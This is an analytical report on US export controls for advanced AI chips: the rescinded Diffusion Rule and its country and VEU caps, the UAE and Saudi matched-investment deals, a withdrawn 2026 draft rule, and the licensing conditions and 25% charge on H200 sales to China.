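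According to the White House, the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" fell below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The White House was counting orders rather than chips, and a few very large orders can contain more chips than thousands of small ones.

BIS's remote-access rule now requires a license at 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that the small-order exception allowed more than twice that amount. The limits serve different purposes, since the exception covered what one buyer received in a year, while the newer threshold covers the computing power that a data center supplies to companies from the restricted countries.

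### How much one country could receive

A country could therefore receive far more than its allocation. Suppose that by 2027 India had received its full allocation of 50,000 H100s under ordinary licenses, two National VEUs had each built up to their cap of 320,000 there, and three Universal VEUs with a million H100s each had placed 7% of them there. India would have 900,000 H100s, eighteen times its allocation, not counting small orders.

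BIS set no limit on the number of VEUs in a country, but each one had to pass BIS's vetting and keep to its security terms. National VEUs also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States. In countries where companies could not meet those conditions, the 50,000 allocation would have been close to a real cap. Elsewhere, it would mainly have limited buyers who did not want VEU status or could not get it.

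### What the limits were for

BIS explained roughly how it arrived at the National VEU caps but not how it chose the 7%, 25% and 50% thresholds, so readers have to infer the reasons for those from the rule's overall aims.

One aim was to stop chips from reaching the restricted countries. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. Licensing would let officials see who was buying, and a cap would limit the damage if a buyer turned out to be a front. The 7% limit fits this aim well, because no government outside the allied group could have seized more than that share of a Universal VEU's computing power. BIS also addressed this risk by requiring VEUs to have procedures against seizure.

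BIS also wanted to protect model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Someone who copies the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's permission and more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping to make a chemical weapon. A stolen copy can spread around the world almost immediately. The rule therefore required a license for the weights of the most advanced closed models, generally those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the allied group.

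The percentages contribute little to this second aim. American companies could store such weights in most of the world without a license if the building met BIS's security terms. A company with 6% of its chips in Brazil and one with 12% could each keep a full copy of a model there, so the building's security would matter far more than the number of chips in it.

The White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described the aim more broadly, as keeping the infrastructure for such training in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS already had a more direct way to do this, because VEUs needed its permission to train a model above the threshold, even in part, outside the allied group. They could, however, do limited fine-tuning of such a model there and run it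 for customers.

BIS probably added percentages to the ban on training because chips are easier to check than their use, though it did not make this argument itself. An inspector can count the servers in a building, but would struggle to tell from outside whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a company's largest training runs need much more than 7% of its chips, it cannot carry them out in a single country outside the group, whatever it says it is doing there.

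The caps also gave American officials something to bargain with. A government could double its country's allocation by cooperating, and a company that qualified as a National VEU could exchange a share of its country's 50,000 H100s for its own cap, which rose to 320,000. BIS wrote that the allocations should encourage companies to qualify for VEU status. The reward for qualifying would have grown, because the country allocation was flat for three years while the National VEU cap grew eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027.

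The 50% limit is the hardest to justify on security grounds. Under the license exception, a British company could buy unlimited chips for a data center in London. An American Universal VEU in the same city had to count every chip against a ceiling, despite its approved security plans and vetted staff. BIS believed some risk of theft remained even in allied countries, but that risk applied to the British company's chips too. The limit makes more sense as industrial policy. The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology", and requiring a minimum share at home serves that purpose whether or not foreign sites are secure.

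### The dispute over the rule

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia, AMD and many of the countries facing new limits objected that the restrictions could push some countries toward Chinese AI technology.

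Any cap on quantity threatened Nvidia's and AMD's revenue, but their argument could still be right. That depends on whether China could supply enough chips of adequate quality to countries that had reached their limits, and on whether those countries would have preferred Chinese chips to accepting American security terms. A country that wanted 60,000 H100s could get them legally by negotiating a higher allocation, helping a local company become a National VEU, or inviting an American cloud company to build there.

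When the US government dropped the rule, it also tried to make the Chinese alternative less attractive. BIS warned the same day that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks violating the EAR. If buyers take that warning seriously, they have fewer alternatives to American chips, which weakens the argument that caps would drive them to China. But a government that already resents American conditions on its chip supply might also resent the warning.

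Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. His criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest because Microsoft could have applied for Universal VEU status and might have gained customers from the caps on other buyers. However, Microsoft also faced the 50% limit.

The text of the rule supports Smith's complaint about reliability. BIS set allocations only until the end of 2027, reserved the right to change them every year, and could revoke a company's status if its government's arrangement with the United States ended. A company planning a data center in Poland or Chile would have known how many chips it could install for three years, but not whether it could expand or modernize after that. To solve this problem, BIS would have needed to extend its commitment rather than raise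 the cap, and it was reluctant to commit for longer while the technology was changing quickly.

The rule also divided the European Union. Only ten of its 27 members were in the allied group, so a company could fill a data center in Berlin without a license but faced limits across the border in Poland. The European Commission argued that this would damage American relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters that EU countries should be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits, and that these countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

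BIS had chosen the allied group on two criteria: whether a government had measures to prevent diversion, and whether the country's companies were likely to use advanced AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. It did not publish assessments of individual countries, so Portugal, for example, could not tell from the rule which criterion it had failed. BIS could have answered much of the European objection by publishing its reasons or explaining how a country could join the group. Instead it offered countries a way to double their allocation, which would still have left Portugal with less access than Spain.

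Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule, while several prominent American technology firms complained that it impeded their business without addressing the security concerns. That complaint goes too far for the rule as a whole, since licensing and site security do address diversion, but it is a fairer criticism of the 50% limit.

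Critics also called the rule too complicated, and they had a point. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that it would total each country's licensed chips "in a given calendar year", but the binding text specified a running total from 2025. The press release used numbers of chips, while the regulation used computing power. VEUs had four reporting dates a year, under two provisions. BIS expected the whole rule to generate only 800 additional submissions, which suggests that few companies would have dealt with it often. For those that did, a mistake could have meant losing the status their foreign data centers depended on.

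### Why BIS dropped it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) two days before companies had to comply with the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one that would ensure American dominance in AI.

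The new administration shared the Biden administration's aim of American leadership but disagreed about how to achieve it. The Biden administration had considered foreign data centers useful but wanted to limit them, because each one carried some risk and might draw the most advanced work away from the United States. The new administration saw those limits as a threat to American leadership because they could reduce American companies' sales and influence. Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to work with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping the technology from adversaries. That goal doesn't specify which countries to trust or how many chips to allow them, questions the Diffusion Rule had tried to settle with a list and a formula.

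ABC News describes the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. It came the same week President Trump visited Middle Eastern countries whose chip imports the rule would have capped. Compliance was about to begin, so BIS had little time to write a replacement first. If it had waited, companies would have had to start applying for licenses under a system the government intended to abolish.

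## Investment in US data centers as a condition of export

The Diffusion Rule required an American company that wanted to build data centers around the world to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped that requirement but kept the idea that chip exports should lead to construction in the United States, now with the buyers paying for it. In agreements it reached in the Persian Gulf in May 2025, foreign governments and companies promised money for American projects in return for access to chips.

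The Biden administration had also used chip exports to bargain with other countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the rule's priorities as including control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals between countries. The Biden administration mainly wanted security in return, while the Trump administration asked for money as well.

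Matched investment never became a general rule. It appears in an agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in vaguer promises from Saudi Arabia, and in a draft regulation that the Commerce Department withdrew on March 13, 2026.

### The agreement with the UAE

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus. The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the agreement promoted major investment in data centers in both countries.

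The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) contains the most specific official wording on matched investment. The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers that would be no smaller than its own and at least "as powerful". The White House presented the agreement as support for the UAE's promise, made two months earlier, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

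The UAE described its side more loosely. According to the UAE Embassy's summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington lists the Abu Dhabi campus alongside Emirati investment in American "digital infrastructure". Neither document gives a ratio.

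None of these texts gives a number of chips. The most often quoted figure, 500,000 a year, comes from anonymous sources. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), two of them described a preliminary agreement that would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest. Fortune (2025) reported the same volume and split, and both accounts said the terms could change. Bloomberg later reported, in an article reproduced as NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), that American officials had at one point planned on only about 100,000 a year.

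If all the chips were B200s, one year's 500,000 would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 18 billion, about 23 times the 790 million that the Diffusion Rule had allocated the UAE for three years. This overstates the change, because American companies with VEU status could have built in the UAE without using the allocation. One year of G42's share, 100,000 B200s, would have been about 4.6 times the allocation. Reuters' sources put the increase at three or four times.

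### How to count a match

Taken literally, the White House wording requires the UAE to pay for at least one gigawatt of data centers in the United States for every gigawatt it has at home. At least half of the combined capacity would then be in the United States, which is close to the Diffusion Rule's 50% threshold, but with a foreign government responsible for meeting it.

The commitment sets no minimum stake for "invest in," so an Emirati fund that owned a tenth of a one-gigawatt data center in Texas might count the full gigawatt or only 100 megawatts toward it. "Powerful" could refer to electricity or to computing. The commitment also covers all data centers in the UAE, including those that American companies own.

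Reuters' sources said the draft agreement set a different test, requiring G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. This would have been easier to check, except for deciding whether two facilities were similar.

Bloomberg described a third version, in which the UAE matches the value of its chip shipments with investment, dollar for dollar. Officials seem to have applied this version. By October 2025, BIS had issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle. A US official told Bloomberg that the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, but would not give the value of the licenses or the investment. Oracle's access to chips for its own operations thus depended partly on the Emirati government's investment decisions.

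The choice of measure matters because a company can meet a dollar-matching requirement without building a new data center in the United States. Suppose an Emirati company imports 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the chips cost $1.4 billion, and the company must invest the same amount in the United States.

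If the company spends the money on a new data center in Ohio, it has to pay for land, buildings, cooling and power equipment as well as chips. Assuming chips make up 60% of the cost, the company can afford 21,000 of them, enough for about 60 megawatts. So even a company that spends every dollar on new construction builds less in Ohio than it does at home.

It could also buy $1.4 billion of existing shares in an American data center operator, but the money would go to the previous shareholders, who might not spend it on data centers. Or it could lend to a project that already had other lenders waiting. The project would install chips, but it would probably have installed them without the loan.

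The Diffusion Rule's 50% threshold never applied to foreign companies, but its formula can be applied to the same purchase. Under that formula, a company that starts with no chips and installs 35,000 abroad would need to install another 35,000 in the United States. A company that already has 200,000 chips in the United States and 100,000 abroad could install 35,000 more abroad without adding any in the United States.

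| Condition and buyer | New chips in the US for 35,000 abroad |
|---|---|
| Dollar match, buyer pays for a new data center | 21,000 |
| Dollar match, buyer purchases existing shares | 0 |
| 50% threshold, company with no chips yet | 35,000 |
| 50% threshold, company with 200,000 chips at home and 100,000 abroad | 0 |

Neither a threshold for computing power in the United States nor a dollar-matching requirement guarantees construction. But inspectors can at least count computing power to check whether a threshold is met, while a dollar match requires someone to decide which payments qualify.

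The UAE could match the cost of its chips without promising any new investment if everything it had already pledged counted. At $40,000 a chip, 500,000 chips a year would cost $20 billion. Before signing the AI agreement, the UAE had promised to invest an average of $140 billion a year in the United States, seven times that amount.

Emirati officials seem to take a broad view of what the partnership includes. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, November 2025) lists data centers alongside energy systems, chip fabrication, advanced manufacturing and critical minerals. A chip factory may be worth more to the United States than another data center, but the White House wording does not describe one.

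### Has the UAE paid?

American officials at first insisted on seeing investment plans. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes finalized Emirati investments as a crucial requirement for Lutnick. The chip delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive and several administration officials. Bloomberg's account of the October licenses suggests that the UAE needed only credible plans and did not have to spend the money first.

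When the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025, the only conditions it gave were security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). According to Just Security, the department had reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before it authorized sales. Investment may therefore have determined when the UAE got its licenses without being a condition BIS could enforce afterwards.

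The main evidence of payment comes from the UAE. In June 2026, Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official who had negotiated the economic framework with him, reviewed a progress report. The report showed the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year investment targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy did not give the targets or the amounts invested. Its examples included an aluminum smelter in Oklahoma, real estate and aviation, but it gave no separate figure for data centers.

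Official totals for Emirati investment in the United States are hard to reconcile. The White House put Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS valued it at over $1 trillion in its July 2026 rule on the UAE. If both figures measured the same thing, the UAE would have had to invest more than $300 billion a year, over twice the rate it had promised. BIS more likely used a broader definition or included pledges, but it did not explain the figure.

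No independent audit of the match is publicly known. An auditor would need a list of projects and the money paid into each, and would then have to find out how much computing power each project brought into service and whether it already had funding. No one can tell from the total alone whether the money built a new data center or bought shares in an existing one.

The July 2026 rule also reduced BIS's leverage over the UAE's investments. G42 and the other approved recipients no longer need licenses, so BIS cannot delay their shipments by withholding individual licenses. BIS wrote that this access would not compromise the American "digital infrastructure buildout". But it said it would decide whether to add other companies to the list based on national security, foreign policy and their compliance records, and did not mention investment.

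### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi arrangement is even vaguer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced a Saudi promise to invest $600 billion in the United States, with first deals in energy, defense, technology and minerals. The Commerce Department later said that both Saudi Arabia and the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States as part of their chip deals. But there is no clear sign that Saudi Arabia accepted a ratio like the UAE's, either in dollars or in data center capacity.

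It is also unclear what the $600 billion includes. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the Saudi commitments included deals for large chip purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. These purchases bring revenue to American companies, but they pay for computing power in Saudi Arabia. If officials counted them toward a match, Saudi Arabia would meet the condition for buying chips through the purchases themselves.

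Alper and Nellis, who saw the 2026 draft rule for Reuters, reported that the administration had required other assurances from the Saudi government before the country could buy advanced chips. In November 2025, Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, got approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips on the same stated security and reporting terms as G42. Humain had advertised 600,000 chips over three years, according to Just Security. As with the UAE, no published accounting links the chips Saudi Arabia received to particular American data centers.

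### The draft rule of 2026

Early in 2026, the Commerce Department tried to turn these deals into a general system. It sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies, and a notice of the review appeared on a government website on February 26. A week later, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that under the draft, companies would need US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country.

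Larger orders faced stricter conditions. The two fullest accounts differ on several of these conditions. One is by Alper and Nellis, and the other is Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relied on press reports.

| Order | Alper and Nellis | Fudan University |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Exempt from licensing if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer's software stops them from joining a larger cluster | Probably a license exception with preconditions, for 1,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent |
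| Up to 100,000 | Assurances between governments | US approval before the company applies for a license, starting at 1,000 chips |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Inspections, with no separate step at 100,000 |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Matched investment and security assurances from the host government |

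For the largest orders, a foreign buyer would have cared most about whether the rule offered a choice between security guarantees and investment or required both. In Reuters' account, Japan could have given guarantees without investing, whereas in Fudan's it would have had to give guarantees and someone would also have had to invest. The accounts also differ on who would invest. Reuters wrote that foreign nations would, while Fudan wrote that the recipient of the chips would.

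The effect of the top threshold also depends on whether it applies to a company or to each installation. Fudan describes it as 200,000 chips for a single entity, while Alper and Nellis mostly refer to the size of an installation. Nscale, a British company, has planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. It could have stayed below a per-installation threshold by dividing the chips among several sites. Under a company-wide threshold, Nscale or the British government might have had to invest in American data centers for the plan to go ahead.

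The draft was in some ways looser than the Diffusion Rule. It covered chips but not model weights, according to Alper and Nellis. Its top threshold of 200,000 B200s equals a TPP of about 7.2 billion, well above the Diffusion Rule's largest cap for a National VEU in one country, which was 5.06 billion in 2027. A company from outside the allied group could have built more than the old rule allowed if it met the new conditions. Companies in allied countries, which the old rule had largely spared, would have been worse off.

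The White House distanced itself from the draft almost immediately. *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the draft did not reflect the president's position on export controls or his policy of encouraging exports of American AI. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said that it wanted to formalize the approach it had taken in the Middle East, and that the new rules would not resemble the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" Diffusion Rule. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the draft also seemed quite burdensome to people who had seen it.

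The department withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026, before opening it to public comment, and gave no reason in its notice. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quotes a US official, who described the text as only ever a draft, and a former official, who thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration.

### Export packages and a tariff exemption

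Three days later, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, which encourages foreign buyers to choose American technology without requiring them to invest. The program carries out a July 2025 executive order. Groups of companies led by American industry offer foreign customers a package that can include chips, data center storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. The groups could submit proposals for 90 days from April 1, 2026.

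A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer of the package and keep it ready for sale to any suitable buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one opportunity and supplies only what it requires, so a cooling-software company could join without finding partners for everything else. The commerce secretary selects the winners in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

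Selected consortia receive priority status and access to federal support, which can include loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. They must still comply with export controls, so a consortium building a data center in a country where chips need a license would have to obtain one.

The program shifts demand to American suppliers, but the data centers are built abroad. A buyer in Kenya might choose Nvidia chips and an American cloud company because federal financing makes the package cheaper. That adds to American sales, but the buyer might compete with data centers in the United States for scarce chips.

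Tariff policy more directly influences where companies build data centers. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow group of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and exempted chips for use in American data centers. Without the exemption, a company importing $1 billion of covered chips for a data center in Virginia would owe $250 million.

Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a data center in Abu Dhabi incur no American import tariff, so the exemption does not make Virginia cheaper than Abu Dhabi. The exemption keeps the tariff from driving construction abroad, but it leaves companies no better off than if there were no tariff. It also places no requirements on foreign buyers, so its effect on construction is separate from that of matched investment.

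### Should buyers have to invest?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements see them as a way to gain both money and influence. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists as benefits new markets for American chips and cloud services, Gulf capital for American AI development, and closer ties between the region's infrastructure and American technology. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, praising Gulf governments' willingness to "reinvest dollar for dollar back in our domestic build-out". McGurk has an interest in the agreements because Cisco is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, but data centers do need large amounts of capital, which Gulf funds have.

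A matching investment requirement can also give the United States continuing influence if BIS releases chips in batches, because a government that stops investing or neglects security can lose the next shipment. If BIS instead granted a single large approval in return for promises, it would have much less to withhold.

The strongest objection is that investment does not protect the exported chips. A data center in Ohio makes it no harder for a Chinese company to rent computing power in Abu Dhabi. Some Trump administration officials told Bloomberg that the UAE accord lacked detailed enough security conditions, and that the United States had not got enough in return for raising the annual volume to 500,000 chips. If officials want both investment and security from a buyer, they may accept less security when the investment is large. The 2026 draft, as Reuters described it, would have made that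 trade explicit by letting investment replace security guarantees on the largest orders, where a diversion would do the most harm.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the Gulf policy by arguing that restrictions push countries toward China. Nvidia had made a similar argument against the Diffusion Rule. The evidence on Huawei weakens part of this argument. Bloomberg reported that the company had offered Emirati customers only a few thousand chips of an older model, along with remote access to better systems in China. Some officials concluded that Huawei had little capacity to compete. If they were right, the United States could have demanded stricter terms without losing the customer, though Huawei may become a stronger competitor than it was in 2025 during the life of a data center.

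Requiring matched investment is harder to justify for allies. Saif Khan, who worked on national security in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the 2026 draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI data centers more secure. But he objected to its worldwide scope, which raised the concern that the administration would use controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". An ally such as Norway already cooperates on export controls, and investing in the US would not make its own data centers more secure. It would have reason to see the condition as a charge for access, and to wonder whether the US would demand more investment once it depended on American chips.

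A matching requirement also favors countries with money to spend. The UAE can draw on sovereign wealth funds, while a poorer country with equally good security would struggle to invest billions in US data centers to be allowed to build its own at home. American cloud companies could build in the poorer country instead, but that country would then have to rent its computing power.

Private deals also keep outsiders from seeing what officials accepted or why. Just Security notes that before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of the US president and his Middle East envoy. The sequence does not prove a connection, but a published formula, with a list of qualifying investments and an audit of the results, would have made such suspicions easier to test. It would also have shown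 whether the United States was getting new data centers in exchange for its chips.

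## Conditions on chip sales to China

For chip sales to China, the Trump administration put most of the conditions on the American seller and took the government's share as a 25% charge on the chips. In the Gulf, it had asked foreign buyers to invest in the United States in return for chips. BIS set the licensing conditions for China in its rule of January 15, 2026, which is in force.

The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to presume that it would refuse a license to send them to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications or commits to submitting them before export, though it can still refuse. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

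### Eligible chips and buyers

A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large AI model.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
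| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS's summary of the rule also limits eligibility to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, although the binding text does not include that date.

Only exports from the United States qualify for the revised license review policy. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries remain under the presumption of denial. Since foundries in Taiwan make these chips, an H200 for a customer in Shenzhen must go to the United States first to qualify.

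The buyer must also be in China or Macau. If a Beijing company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. This is odd, because American officials could probably inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

### Supply for American customers

The exporter certifies that its sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer. The certification covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider US customers waiting for its newer Blackwell chips when it applies to export H200s.

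BIS could check the certification by comparing the exporter's order book with its deliveries, or by asking American cloud companies how long they have been waiting. But the certification allows for "normal lead times", which the rule does not define. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, cloud companies' chips were sold out, and memory and foundry capacity were constraining supply. Long waits are normal in such a shortage, so an exporter could make the certification while its American customers were still waiting for chips.

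The exporter also certifies that chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. The exporter can easily certify this for chips already in inventory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* puts Nvidia's inventory at 700,000 H200s. New production is harder to certify because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. To check the certification, BIS would need TSMC's production schedule and a judgment about what the factory would have made instead. The exporter may not know what the factory would have made either, since a competitor might have wanted the same capacity.

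### The 50% cap

For each product, the exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidence that total exports to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Under the binding text, both amounts are measured in total processing performance (TPP). The count runs from the product's first shipment to US customers to the date of the application.

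Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to US customers. It may send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. If it has already sent 400,000, its next license can cover up to 100,000. If it ships another 200,000 to US customers, the cap rises to 600,000. The cap never falls, because the rule counts shipments rather than chips still in use. A chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no US sales.

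BIS wrote that the conditions as a whole should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap does little to ensure this, because it compares sales of only one product. In the example, the American H200s have a total TPP of 15.8 billion, and China's 500,000 would have half that. If US customers also bought 3,000,000 B200s, China's allowance would equal about 6% of the American total. The cap would still be 500,000 H200s, even though the American lead would be much larger.

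Other chips add to China's total. AMD's MI325X has a separate cap based on AMD's US sales. Chinese chips do not count toward the caps, and neither do American chips too weak to need a license. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The RTX Pro 5500 is less powerful and complies with the export controls.

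BIS can check the cap with simple arithmetic, because it gets the US shipment figures from the exporter and can compare them with customs and sales records. Outsiders cannot do this without the unit sales. *Regulations and implications* puts the cap at 900,000 H200-equivalents, but this is an estimate and would require US sales of 1.8 million.

### Testing before export

An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The lab must be headquartered there, must not be controlled by companies from the restricted countries, and must have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer beyond its fee. It certifies that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speed do not exceed what the exporter declared, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and the lab's clients then lose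 case-by-case review until they find another lab.

The lab may test a representative sample of its own choosing, and the rule sets no sample size. If 1% of a large batch were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 100 chips would miss all of them about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time.

Mislabeled chips are probably not the main risk, because Nvidia would be risking its whole export business to slip a few faster processors into a shipment. Testing chips in America also cannot show who uses them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the binding text lists only technical specifications. The requirement also brings the chips into the United States, where customs officers can tax them.

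### What the Chinese buyer must promise

The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no such user will have remote access to them. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers, and the exporter submits that description to BIS along with details of the building's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

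The promises also cover what customers make with the chips. A buyer that runs a cloud service may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. The rule has no exception for open models, so read literally, it would prevent Alibaba from publishing the weights of such a model for anyone to download, as it has done with many of its models.

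BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate. It can check documents against each other, but its officials cannot inspect a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation, and the exporter has little power over what happens there after the sale. These promises are therefore the hardest conditions to verify, even though they concern the military use that the controls exist to prevent.

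### The government's share of the money

The first revenue arrangement concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. In August 2025, the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Later that month, Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the government had not published a regulation codifying the requirement. VectorShift puts H20 sales at only about $50 million in the following quarter, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

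The 25% charge on the H200, which President Trump announced in December 2025, has a firmer basis because the government collects it through the January tariff on imports of advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, customs collects the duty when the chips arrive in the United States for inspection. At an assumed import value of $30,000, the duty on one H200 would be $7,500.

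A tariff applies to the value of the goods on arrival, not to the seller's revenue, so the government may receive less than 25% of the final price. The importer owes the tariff before the Chinese customer receives the goods. Customs law often allows a refund on re-exported goods, so the tariff raises money only if the importer cannot claim one.

Critics could object to both arrangements on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, forbids fees in connection with license applications. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State".

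The 15% arrangement fits the first prohibition closely, because the companies would pay to receive licenses. The government could reply that they agreed voluntarily, but a company that cannot sell without a license has little choice. The constitutional argument is weaker than it first appears, because a court might find that the clause does not apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, which are not exported from an American state.

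The H200 charge has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Customs collects it under tariff law when the chips arrive in the United States, so it is formally neither a license fee nor an export tax. But BIS will consider a license only if the chips come through the United States, and the tariff exempts chips that stay there for use in data centers. A court that considered substance over form might therefore treat the tariff as a charge on exports to China. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of port services. The 25% H200 charge also depends on value. However, courts have long allowed import duties, even on goods that the importer plans to sell abroad.

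No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Nvidia and AMD would be the natural challengers, but they have a good reason not to sue the government, which grants the licenses they want.

### What reached China

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that each could buy up to 75,000. Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was promoting domestic chips and reportedly feared that shipping the H200s through the United States could leave hidden vulnerabilities in them. The American conditions may therefore have made the chips less attractive to the Chinese officials who had to approve their import.

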